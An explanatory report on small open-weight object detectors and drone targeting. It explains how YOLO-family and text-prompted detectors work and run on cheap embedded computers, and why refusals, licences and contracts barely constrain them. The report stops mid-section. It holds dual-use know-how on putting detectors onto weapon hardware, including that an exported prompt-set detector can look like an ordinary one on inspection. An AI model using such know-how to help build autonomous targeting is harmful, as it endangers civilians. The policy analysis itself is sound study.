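# Open-weight edge vision models and the limits of model-level controls on machine targeting

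## Vision models, drone targeting and the kinds of control at issue

A vision model is a computer program trained on example pictures to identify what is in an image. The most common kind in small devices is the object detector, which returns a box around each object it finds in an image, with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Farmers use detectors to count cattle, and rescue teams use them to look for missing walkers. Anyone can download one for free and run it on an embedded computer, a small, low-power computer built into a device such as a drone. Armed forces now use such models to find and follow targets from the air.

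*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Ukrainian firms sell target recognition and automatic steering as separate modules, usually smaller than a bar of soap. Each module holds a chip with its software and sometimes a camera. The firms prefer small models trained on small sets of images because these run fast on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. They also save time and money by building on open-source vision software and existing models. In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while the country built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds.

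The developers of the largest AI models restrict what people can do with them. Their chatbots refuse some requests for help with weapons, and the trained models usually stay on the companies' own servers, where the companies can monitor how customers use them. But someone can download a detector that recognises vehicles and run it on a computer the size of a credit card, without a network connection or anyone's permission. If a leading chatbot refuses to help that person with a drone, the refusal does not affect the detector, though it may withhold help the person needed with another part of the work. How much that matters depends on the marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

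### What a targeting system does

"Targeting" involves several tasks, and a vision model does only some of them. A drone searching for a missing walker on a mountain has to do the same tasks, so it can serve as an example in place of a military drone.

| Function | In the mountain rescue | What performs it | Where a person may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | The drone flies back and forth over a slope with its camera running | A pilot or an autopilot | Setting the area and the time |
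| Detecting | Something stands out from the grass and rock | The vision model | Setting how high a score must be before the software reports it |
| Classifying | The thing is a person and not a sheep | The vision model | Checking the picture |
| Choosing | One of the three people on the slope is the missing walker | A person, or a rule in the software | Picking that individual |
| Following | The walker stays in the box while moving behind a tree | The vision model, together with tracking software | Correcting a box that has jumped to someone else |
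| Steering | The drone flies to the walker and hovers overhead | An autopilot, fed with the walker's position in the picture | Taking back the controls, if the radio link still works |

Militaries call the vision model's part in targeting automatic target recognition. The CSIS study of Ukraine divides it into detection, classification and tracking. None of these tasks is inherently military. Skydio, an American drone maker, developed its tracking software in 2014 for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for wartime reconnaissance. The software does much the same job whether it is tracking a skier or a truck. This is a problem for any control that depends on telling a military vision model from a civilian one.

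Choosing among detected objects is a separate task from detecting them. Given a picture of three walkers, a detector returns three boxes marked "person", each with a score, but this output doesn't show which walker is lost. Either somebody looks at the pictures or the software applies a rule, the simplest being to go to the first person found. A bad rule will send the drone to the wrong walker, but writing a rule takes ordinary programming, not a better vision model. Whether a weapon selects its own targets therefore does not depend much on how advanced its vision model is.

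American policy follows the same logic. The Pentagon categorizes autonomous weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than by the weapon's technical sophistication (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Weapons that select their own targets also predate modern vision models. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radar transmitters on its own. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) treats the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

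### Terminal guidance and autonomous target selection

Terminal guidance is automatic steering towards an already chosen object in the last part of a flight. A pilot flies the drone by radio and marks a vehicle on the screen, then the software tracks the vehicle and steers the drone the rest of the way. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it dives, worked roughly this way. According to Just Security, people largely piloted the weapon and had to give up control only for the final dive.

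Armies want terminal guidance because radio links fail. In *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 CSIS analysis, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe the operator link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, since jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. The earlier CSIS study puts the success rate of drone strikes at about 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. These figures are rough because the study rests on interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems. Still, the gap is large enough to explain the demand, and achieving the higher rate does not require software to choose targets.

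In autonomous target selection, software rather than a person chooses the specific object to attack. A person may still have launched the weapon, drawn the search area on a map and named the kind of object to look for. *Target Selection by Machines*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, calls the capacity to select without a person the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. This capacity separates such weapons from tools that inform a human decision and from weapons that deliver force against a target a human chose in advance.

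The most detailed official definitions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in American weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the directive explicitly includes terminal guidance onto such targets in this category. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, adds that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human always makes any assessment left to the operator.

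A specific target group must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general class of targets or a type such as one model of tank. This matters for vision models because an ordinary object detector outputs only a class, such as "truck", and doesn't identify the particular truck an operator has in mind. When an operator tells the software to find a truck and leaves the rest to it, the operator has named only a class, and the software selects the truck. With the same detector and drone, an operator can instead select a truck by marking it on the screen, leaving the software only to follow it and steer.

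Diplomats have reached a similar position in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters. The draft is not law. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a UN conference in November 2026 left open whether any future rules will be binding, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States and Russia.

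Small changes of wording can erase the distinction. A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2026 counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without human intervention or contact. Because the bill uses "or" instead of "and", a drone that loses its radio link and completes its dive onto a vehicle the pilot marked would seem to qualify, since it engages without further communication. On a literal reading, so would a weapon that can only label what is in front of its camera. According to the Lieber Institute, members of the expert group have argued for two years over whether the word "identify" belongs in the group's text.

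Specialists also write loosely about autonomy. Bondar and Mande state that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later in the same analysis they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The most likely explanation is that they use a stricter definition in the first statement, under which a drone would receive a goal and work out everything else, including its route. A drone that doesn't meet that definition could still select its own target.

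Even careful wording leaves some cases unclear. Just Security describes a swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation. Policy can also limit a weapon to less autonomy than it is technically capable of. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each engagement. Conversely, some analysts concluded that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone marketed as human-operated, as a fully autonomous weapon, which the manufacturer disputes. Readers can conclude very little from a report that a drone has "AI targeting" unless they know who or what selected the target, and when.

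Targets can also be chosen away from the drone. Bondar and Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should extend to the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once. Such software can run on a server far from any camera, and a large general-purpose model could be part of it. A developer's controls might then partly restrict the choice of targets without restricting their detection.

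### Open-weight, hosted and frontier models

Training a model produces mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and people use it over a network. CSIS's 2024 policy brief *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* gives Llama, Mistral and Qwen as examples of open models, and GPT-4 and Claude as models that users could reach only through the developer's interface. A company can also host an open-weight model, but a customer who dislikes the host's rules can download a copy and run it elsewhere.

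A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term describes ability, while "open-weight" and "hosted" describe access. Public debate about open weights has mostly concerned large models, as did early regulation. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold for government review at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Training a small object detector takes a minute fraction of that.

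Fine-tuning adapts a model to a new task, and distillation transfers ability from a large model to a smaller one. In fine-tuning, an existing model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. A grower might fine-tune a detector of everyday objects on photographs of diseased leaves. This requires access to the weights or a host that offers fine-tuning as a service. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. The grower might have a large model label thousands of leaf photographs, then train a small detector on those labels. The grower needs access to the large model only while it labels the photographs.

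### Model-level controls and the points where they act

A model-level control is a restriction on an AI model or on access to it. DoDD 3000.09 is not one, since it binds the people who develop and use American weapons, whatever software is inside. The main model-level controls are these:

- Refusals act on a request, when a model trained to decline certain kinds of help gets a question of that kind.
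- Usage policies and account monitoring act on an account, which the provider can review, limit or close.
- Contract terms act on a contract, when a customer such as a defence ministry signs or renews it.
- Licences act on a download, because the user accepts the developer's conditions by taking the weights.
- Technical limits built into weights act on a copy of the model, when someone tries to run it or train it further for a purpose that the developer wanted to block.
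- Withholding of weights acts before any download, since the developer publishes nothing to copy.
- Export rules act at a border, which a file can cross over the internet as well as in a suitcase.

In this debate, "licensing" can also mean a government permit to release a model, and some proposals in the 2024 CSIS brief would require one. Such a rule acts on the developer before publication, much as withholding does.

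Customers sometimes push back against these controls. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The developer Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures against the company, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that a presidential memorandum in June then required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. Contract terms had force in this dispute because the Pentagon wanted a model from a particular supplier. They would have had none over a detector that anyone could download.

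Each control on the list can work only if the user has to pass the point where it acts. Even then it can fail, since a model may not refuse and a user may not read the licence. If the user can bypass that point, the quality of the control makes no difference. The person with the vehicle detector on a credit-card-sized computer sends no request, holds no account and has signed no contract. They did download the model, which came with a licence, and may have crossed a border, but the copy keeps running after those points have passed.

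The word "must" matters a great deal, because whether it applies depends on what else is available. CSIS made this point about government licensing in 2024, when it said that the success of a licensing regime depends on how readily the technology spreads, and asked whether Chinese open models would replace American ones. Hardware has the same problem. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried an Nvidia minicomputer, which The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies as a Jetson Orin module. The minicomputer is not on sale in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

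A control can also do well on this test. Ukrainian firms encrypt the software on their drones, and the CSIS study found that this slows an enemy who captures one. Copying the hardware takes weeks, but the encrypted software is much harder to reproduce, and anyone who wants that particular model has to get past the encryption. Distillation from a hosted model also leaves a record of requests on the developer's servers. The developer can look for the pattern and close the account, but only while the small model still needs the large one.

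## How small object detectors work and what they need to run

A detector that runs on a drone without help from a server has to be small and fast. Researchers who test detectors on embedded computers often use YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of models that began in 2015. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call YOLO the most widely deployed kind of real-time detector in industry. They work for Ultralytics, which makes the current version, so they have an interest in saying this, but nearly all the tests described in this section used YOLO models.

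### From picture to boxes

Earlier detectors worked in two stages. R-CNN, a leading design before YOLO, first marked about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object, then ran a classifier on each one. This took more than 40 seconds per picture. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, replaced both stages with one neural network that predicts all the boxes and classes in a single pass. On a desktop graphics card, it processed 45 pictures per second. Two-stage detectors later became much faster, but on the Jetson TX2, an older embedded computer, they still managed less than one picture per second, according to Ranjan, Kothawade and colleagues (2026), in *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?*

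Suppose a farmer wants to count the cattle in drone photographs. The software first shrinks each picture to a fixed size, which was 448 by 448 pixels in the original YOLO and is usually 640 by 640 today. Each resized picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. In most layers, the computer slides a small grid of weights across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results, an operation called convolution. One grid might give high results at edges and another at patches of brown. Later layers do the same with the results of earlier ones, so they can pick out larger patterns, such as the outline of a cow's back. Software sets the weights during training by comparing the network's boxes with boxes that people have drawn and adjusting the weights to reduce the difference.

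The last layers turn these patterns into boxes. Redmon and colleagues divided the picture into a 7-by-7 grid and assigned each object to the cell containing its centre. Each cell predicted two boxes, giving 98 per picture. Each box had a position, width, height and confidence score, and each cell had one set of probabilities for 20 classes. Multiplying a box's confidence by its cell's probability for "cow" gave the box's score as a cow. Since each cell could predict only two boxes and one class, the model did badly on groups of small objects, such as flocks of birds. Current models predict far more boxes. According to Ultralytics, YOLO26 produces 8,400 candidates per picture, each with four numbers for position and size and one score per class.

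Most of these candidates fall on empty grass and get very low scores. The software drops every box that scores below a set threshold, but several boxes usually remain on each cow. The standard way to remove the duplicates is non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the best remaining box. If two cows stand close together, their boxes may overlap so much that the software deletes a correct one. YOLO26 has an optional mode that produces one box per object and skips this step, but it is off by default because it is slightly less accurate.

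The farmer can then count the cattle by counting the remaining boxes.

### How researchers measure accuracy

A detector's box rarely matches the true outline exactly, so researchers need a rule for deciding when it is close enough. They use intersection over union (IoU), which compares the detector's box with one drawn by a person:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

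IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Suppose a cow's head fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the right size but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The overlap is 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and the combined area is 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,400 = 13,600, so the IoU is 0.47. With a square of 400 by 400 pixels, the same error gives an IoU of 0.82. Under a common rule, a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so only the second box counts.

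A box that matches a real cow is a true positive. The detector's mistakes are counted as false positives, which are boxes that don't match a real cow, and false negatives, which are cows without a matching box.

Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

If a field holds 50 cows and the detector returns 48 boxes, 45 of them correct, its precision is 45/48, or 0.94, and its recall is 45/50, or 0.90. The farmer's count is only two short because the three false boxes partly offset the five missed cows.

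Raising the score threshold usually removes false boxes but also loses real cows. To judge a detector at all thresholds together, researchers plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, called average precision (AP). If p(r) is the precision at recall r, then:

AP = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

Mean average precision (mAP) = (AP of class 1 + … + AP of class C) ÷ C, for C classes

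For mAP50, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct. The stricter mAP50-95 averages the results at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so detectors score higher when their boxes fit closely.

A detector's mAP50 and mAP50-95 scores can differ greatly. *UAV-Based Computer Vision for Cattle Detection and Feed Bunk Spatial Analysis* (Torrente, Giaretta and colleagues, 2026) tested a small YOLOv8 model that detects the heads and backs of cattle in pictures from a drone 15 metres above a Brazilian feedlot. The model scored 84.3 percent on mAP50 but only 35.5 percent on mAP50-95, which means it found most of the animals but often drew loose boxes. The small size of the heads is probably part of the reason. In the shrunken images, each pixel covers about 3 centimetres of ground, so a head half a metre long spans only about 16 pixels. Shifting a box that size by 3 pixels both horizontally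 and vertically is enough to bring its IoU below 0.5.

Loose bounding boxes may be good enough for counting. Ranjan and colleagues, who used detectors to find dead fish in a tank, note that a close fit matters more when the fish overlap.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the pictures, so a single published score is a poor guide to how a detector will do over a different field. *Overhead Wildlife Locator (OWL)* (2026) compared several detectors on aerial surveys of animals. A large YOLO11 model was almost perfect on one set of drone pictures of cattle, but on another livestock set, the same kind of model lost precision earlier and more steeply than any of the others.

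### Why a few hundred pictures can be enough

A network that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its training pictures, including what an edge looks like. In pretraining, developers train the network on a large general collection of pictures, so that others can fine-tune it for their own task without repeating much of that learning. Edges, textures and outlines help to identify almost any object, so much of what the network has learned carries over to a new class.

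The original YOLO used this approach. Redmon and colleagues spent about a week training its first 20 layers to classify pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 classes. They then added six layers with random weights and trained the whole network to draw boxes around objects. Today, users can download detectors already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled classes.

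Ranjan and colleagues started from downloaded pretrained weights when they trained 12 YOLO models to tell live from dead salmon. The three YOLOv8 models reached 90 percent mAP50 with 400 training images, made up of 200 original photographs and an altered copy of each. The two smaller YOLO26 models needed 1,000 images, including copies, to reach that score. Beyond that, more images brought little improvement for any model. The task was fairly easy, since all the pictures came from one tank and dead fish float belly-up. The researchers did not train any model from random weights, so their results do not show how many pictures pretraining saved.

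Fine-tuning takes little computing power too. Training each model on all 2,800 images took 19 to 42 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. The small YOLO26 model needed roughly 2 × 10^16 operations, assuming 100 passes through the images and three times as many operations per image as in detection. The 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order is billions of times higher. Someone who starts from a free pretrained detector will probably find labelled pictures of the new class harder to get than computing power, and AI developers have little control over who collects such pictures.

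### Memory and computing power

Two simple formulas show roughly whether a computer can run a model:

Memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Operations per second = operations per image × images per second

A detector with about 7 million parameters would need about 15 billion operations per image, judging by the two smallest YOLO26 models. Ultralytics lists 2.4 million parameters and 5.5 billion operations per image for YOLO26n ("nano"), and 9.5 million parameters and 20.9 billion operations for YOLO26s ("small").

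The Jetson Orin Nano Super is a common embedded computer that NVIDIA launched at $249. It has 8 GB of memory, draws at most 25 watts and can perform up to 17 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone reportedly came from the same Orin family.

The developers of leading hosted models generally do not publish their models' sizes, so the comparison with a frontier model requires some assumptions. The table below assumes that the model has one trillion parameters, splits each picture into 500 pieces, called tokens, and performs two operations per parameter for each token.

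| | Detector, 7 million parameters | Frontier-scale model, 1 trillion parameters (assumed) | Jetson Orin Nano Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bytes per parameter | 28 MB | 4 TB | 8 GB of memory |
| Weights at 2 bytes | 14 MB | 2 TB | 8 GB |
| Weights at 1 byte | 7 MB | 1 TB | 8 GB |
| Weights at half a byte | 3.5 MB | 500 GB | 8 GB |
| Operations per image | 15 billion | 1,000 trillion | |
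| Operations per second at 30 images per second | 0.45 trillion | 30,000 trillion | At most 17 trillion |

The detector's weights fill less than half a percent of the computer's memory, and its arithmetic takes less than 3 percent of the computer's peak speed. The frontier-scale model would need more than 60 times the computer's memory, even at half a byte per parameter, and almost 1,800 times its peak speed. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but all the weights still have to be stored. Even NVIDIA's much larger Jetson AGX Thor, which has 128 GB of memory and draws up to 130 watts, could hold only about a quarter of the assumed model. For now, a small drone can use a model of this size only over a network, where the provider's controls apply.

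Some language models do fit on a small drone, however. NVIDIA says the Orin Nano Super can run models with up to 8 billion parameters. At half a byte each, 8 billion parameters take up 4 GB. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model stored this way, produced about 19 tokens per second in NVIDIA's test.

Real detectors run well below the computer's peak speed. At 17 trillion operations per second, YOLO26s, which needs 20.9 billion operations per image, would process more than 800 images per second. Ultralytics' *Quick Start Guide* for Jetson computers reports a measured speed of about 140, and even that excludes the time spent preparing the images and processing the results.

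The weights take up only part of the memory a detector needs. The computer also has to store the results of each layer while it works, and these grow with the picture. In *SDG-Track* (2025), a study of drone tracking, the largest YOLO11 model ran on an Orin Nano at 640 by 640 pixels but ran out of memory at 1920 by 1080. Larger pictures also slow the model down. The smallest YOLO11 model processed 120.6 images per second at the smaller size but only 23.8 at the larger one, which has about five times as many pixels. Shrinking the pictures makes the model faster but leaves fewer pixels on a distant object.

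### Quantisation

Developers usually train detectors with parameters of 32 bits, or 4 bytes, each. Quantisation means storing the parameters in fewer bits. Using 16 bits halves the memory, and using 8 bits halves it again. Since an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, the software chooses a step size and rounds each weight to the nearest step:

Stored number = weight ÷ step size, rounded to a whole number

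With a step of 0.005, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 25, which the computer later reads as 25 × 0.005 = 0.125. Each error is small, but errors across millions of weights can shift boxes and scores. In return, the computer moves less data, and many chips calculate faster with short numbers.

Ultralytics' figures for YOLO26s on the Orin Nano Super show how this works in practice:

| Bits per parameter | Expected size | Actual file size | Time per image | mAP50-95 |
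|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 38.0 MB | 38.2 MB | 13.6 ms | 56.6% |
| 16 | 19.0 MB | 21.3 MB | 7.2 ms | 56.5% |
| 8 | 9.5 MB | 12.7 MB | 5.3 ms | 54.7% |

The expected sizes come from the memory formula. The actual files are slightly larger, presumably because they hold more than the parameters. The accuracy figures come from only 128 pictures, so the differences between rows are more useful than the scores. On the full COCO test, YOLO26s scores 48.6 percent.

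Going from 32 to 16 bits nearly doubled the speed with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit of going down to 8 bits is less certain. Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, ran YOLO26s on the same type of computer to find fruit in orchards. Running at 8 bits used 12 to 14 percent less energy than at 16 bits but was not meaningfully faster, and accuracy fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points. A licence-plate reader on an Orin Nano sped up much more, from 44.6 images per second at 32 bits to 89.2 at 16 bits and 147 at 8 bits (*A Unified Framework for License Plate Identification and Character-Recognition*, 2026). How much quantisation helps seems to depend on the model and the software that runs it, but a 7-million-parameter detector fits easily in memory without it.

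### Tests on embedded computers

The fruit and fish studies measured both accuracy and speed for YOLO26 models:

| Task | Study | Computer | Model | mAP50-95 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mangoes | Dimitrovski and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano Super | YOLO26s, 16-bit | 72.1% | 74.6 |
| Finding apples | Dimitrovski and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano Super | YOLO26s, 16-bit | 49.2% | 66.8 |
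| Finding live and dead fish | Ranjan and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | YOLO26n | 71.3% | 7.5 |
| Finding live and dead fish | Ranjan and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | YOLO26m | 71.8% | 1.05 |

The Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer, ran the nano model at 7.5 images per second without a graphics processor. That was fast enough to watch for dead fish but too slow to process every frame of ordinary video. The medium model, YOLO26m, has about nine times as many parameters and ran much slower, but it was barely more accurate at this task. The Pi overheated within minutes until the researchers added a fan and a heat sink. The Jetson drew about 12 watts in the fruit tests.

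A working system also has to decode the video, prepare each picture and follow objects from one frame to the next. With all these steps included, Dimitrovski and colleagues' system still ran at 45 to 54 frames per second, faster than their video's 30 frames per second. *Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (2026) reports a test on the larger Jetson AGX Orin in which the detector took about 2 milliseconds per frame but the complete process took almost 10.

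A system with a fast detector can still fail to track objects from one frame to the next. Dimitrovski and colleagues used tracking software to link the boxes on each apple across frames, then counted the apples that crossed a line in the picture. In three videos with 213 crossings, the system counted 149, of which 134 were correct. When the camera moved sideways past a single row of trees, the system did best, and its total was 6 percent too low, partly because 13 false counts offset some of the 18 missed apples. When the camera moved forward between two rows, the count was 52 percent too low.

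Speeds from different studies are hard to compare. *SDG-Track* gives 120.6 frames per second for YOLO11n on an Orin Nano, while *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) gives 37.3 for the same model and type of computer. Differences in power settings, software and what the researchers timed could all contribute to the gap. Both speeds are well above the 20 frames per second that the second study cites as a typical minimum for a drone flying at less than 30 km/h.

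### Who has released the YOLO models

No single developer controls the YOLO line. At least seven groups have released the main numbered versions:

| Version | Year | Released by |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 2015 | Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Facebook |
| YOLOv2 | 2016 | Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi, two of the original authors |
| YOLOv3 | 2018 | Redmon and Farhadi |
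| YOLOv4 | 2020 | Alexey Bochkovskiy and researchers at Academia Sinica in Taiwan |
| YOLOv5 | 2020 | Ultralytics |
| YOLOv6 | 2022 | Meituan, a Chinese delivery company |
| YOLOv7 | 2022 | The YOLOv4 team |
| YOLOv8 | 2023 | Ultralytics |
| YOLOv9 | 2024 | Researchers at Academia Sinica and other Taiwanese institutions |
| YOLOv10 | 2024 | Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing |
| YOLO11 | 2024 | Ultralytics |
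| YOLOv12 | 2025 | Researchers at the University at Buffalo and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| YOLOv13 | 2025 | Researchers at Tsinghua and other Chinese universities |
| YOLO26 | January 2026 | Ultralytics |

Work on YOLO continued after its inventor, Redmon, gave up computer vision research in early 2020, partly because of its military uses. The Bochkovskiy team published YOLOv4 within months. The groups also borrow from each other. Jocher and colleagues credit YOLOv10 with introducing the design that makes duplicate removal unnecessary, and Ultralytics developed that design further for YOLO26.

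Ultralytics has more influence than the table suggests, because many researchers use its software to train and run their models. It could change its licence terms or withhold a future model. According to Ultralytics, its next version, YOLO27, was still unreleased in late November 2026. But people would still have the old versions, which remain useful. In the fish study, all 12 models scored within about one percentage point of each other on mAP50, although their designs dated from 2020 to 2026. Newer versions do better on harder tests, with YOLO26 scoring 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than YOLO11 on COCO. Users who want something newer than the last free YOLO could also turn to other fast detector families, such as RT-DETR and D-FINE.

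## Detectors and vision-language models that take text prompts

The detectors described so far can find only the classes in their training data. A detector trained on COCO finds people, dogs and boats, but not tents. A mountain rescue team that wants to find tents would have to fine-tune it on labelled pictures of them. An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a text prompt names, so the team can type "tent" without fine-tuning the model. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, so the team could ask it whether a tent looks abandoned.

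Small open-weight open-vocabulary detectors and vision-language models both run on embedded computers. The detectors can be nearly as fast as ordinary ones, but they are less accurate than a detector trained for the job, especially on aerial images. The vision-language models can answer questions that no detector can, but they often take seconds per answer.

### How a detector matches words to parts of a picture

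The last layer of a fixed-class detector holds a separate set of weights for each class. An open-vocabulary detector replaces those weights with the output of a second network, the text encoder, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. The image network produces an embedding of the same length for each candidate box, and the software compares the two.

This works only if the embedding of the word "tent" resembles the embeddings of boxes that contain tents. Developers create this resemblance by training the model on pictures with captions. OpenAI trained CLIP, which it released in 2021, on hundreds of millions of picture-caption pairs. The training moved each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions.

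Jocher and colleagues give the scoring formula for YOLOE-26, the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26. In simplified form:

Score = sigmoid(scale × (box embedding · prompt embedding) + offset)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The sigmoid function converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, and training sets the scale and the offset. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a box has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), "tent" has (0.6, 0.8) and "boat" has (1, 0). The dot products are 0.96 for "tent" and 0.80 for "boat". With a scale of 20 and an offset of −17, the scores are 0.90 and 0.27, so the software labels the box "tent".

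The text encoder runs only when the user changes the prompt. According to Ultralytics' *YOLOE* documentation, the encoder for YOLOE-26 is a file of about 254 MB, far larger than the small detectors it is used with. The drone doesn't have to carry the encoder, because the user can set the prompts beforehand and export the detector as a file that behaves like a standard YOLO model. The exported file no longer accepts new prompts, and anyone who inspected the drone might find what looks like an ordinary detector with two or three classes.

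Long lists of prompts slow the detector down because it compares every candidate box with every prompt. In Ultralytics' test on an ordinary processor, increasing the number of prompts from 80 to 1,203 added about 19 percent to the time per image, and increasing it to 4,585 added about 89 percent. Instead of typing prompts, YOLOE users can also draw a box around an example or have the model label objects from a built-in list of 4,585 names.

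The wording of a prompt can change what the detector finds. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes a system for road scenes that drew boxes around people on advertising billboards when given the prompt "person". Changing the prompt to "pedestrian" made it match the intended people. "Excavator" and "bulldozer" also worked better than "construction vehicle".

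Most of these detectors compress the whole prompt into one embedding, which works for names but not for relationships. Ultralytics warns that YOLOE can't reliably handle "damaged", "left-most" or "the one being carried". *Ref-YOLO-World* (Aoki, Bekku and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate embedding for each word or part of a word, so the detector can match "black" and "sunglasses" to different features of the same person. On a public test whose descriptions average about eight words, the model put its box on the correct object 81 percent of the time. A version for phones processed 15.7 images per second on an iPhone 15 Pro.

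A rescue team could therefore describe one of three walkers by clothing and position, whereas an ordinary detector would put a box on all three. The team then makes part of the selection by writing the prompt. Because the description may also fit somebody else, this is not the same as a person picking out an individual on the screen.

### From the early designs to current releases

*Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026) describes three influential early designs. OWL-ViT (2022) adapted a CLIP network to draw boxes around objects. Grounding DINO (2023) mixed text and image features inside the detector. Its text features therefore depend on the image, and the computer has to recompute them for every video frame. YOLO-World (2024) put CLIP's text embeddings into a YOLO detector and kept them independent of the image, so it could reuse them across frames.

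The change made detection much faster. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) lists 3.2 images per second for Grounding DINO and 52.1 for YOLO-World, presumably on a desktop graphics card.

Researchers at Tsinghua University released YOLOE in March 2025 under the AGPL-3.0 licence, according to Roboflow's *YOLO26 vs YOLOE*. Ultralytics then rebuilt it on YOLO26. *WeDetect* (Fu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a detector from Tencent's WeChat group, also keeps text and image separate. It can store the embeddings of the boxes it finds and search them later, so a rescue team could search last week's flights for something nobody had thought to look for at the time.

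*Light-Weight Cross-Modal Enhancement Method with Benchmark Construction for UAV-based Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (2025) describes a text-prompted detector that ran on a Jetson Orin NX aboard a flying drone and sent its results to a ground station. The detector did better than YOLO-World in crowded scenes such as car parks.

### Accuracy without training on the class

YOLOE-26s, the small version, has 10.7 million parameters and needs 21.9 billion operations per image, almost the same as YOLO26s. On LVIS, a public test with 1,203 categories of everyday objects, it scores 30.8 percent mAP50-95 with text prompts. YOLO26s scores 48.6 percent on COCO, but comparing the two scores isn't fair because COCO has only 80 classes. Ultralytics says that a YOLO model trained on the user's own classes will do better on those classes.

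YOLOE-26's LVIS score probably overstates how well it handles new words, because many common objects in LVIS also appear in its training images. Its score on rare categories is a better guide, at 23.9 percent compared with 33.0 percent on frequent ones.

Accuracy can fall much further in pictures from above. Tsourveloudis tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 drone and satellite pictures containing 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. None of the detectors had any extra training on aerial pictures. The results use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

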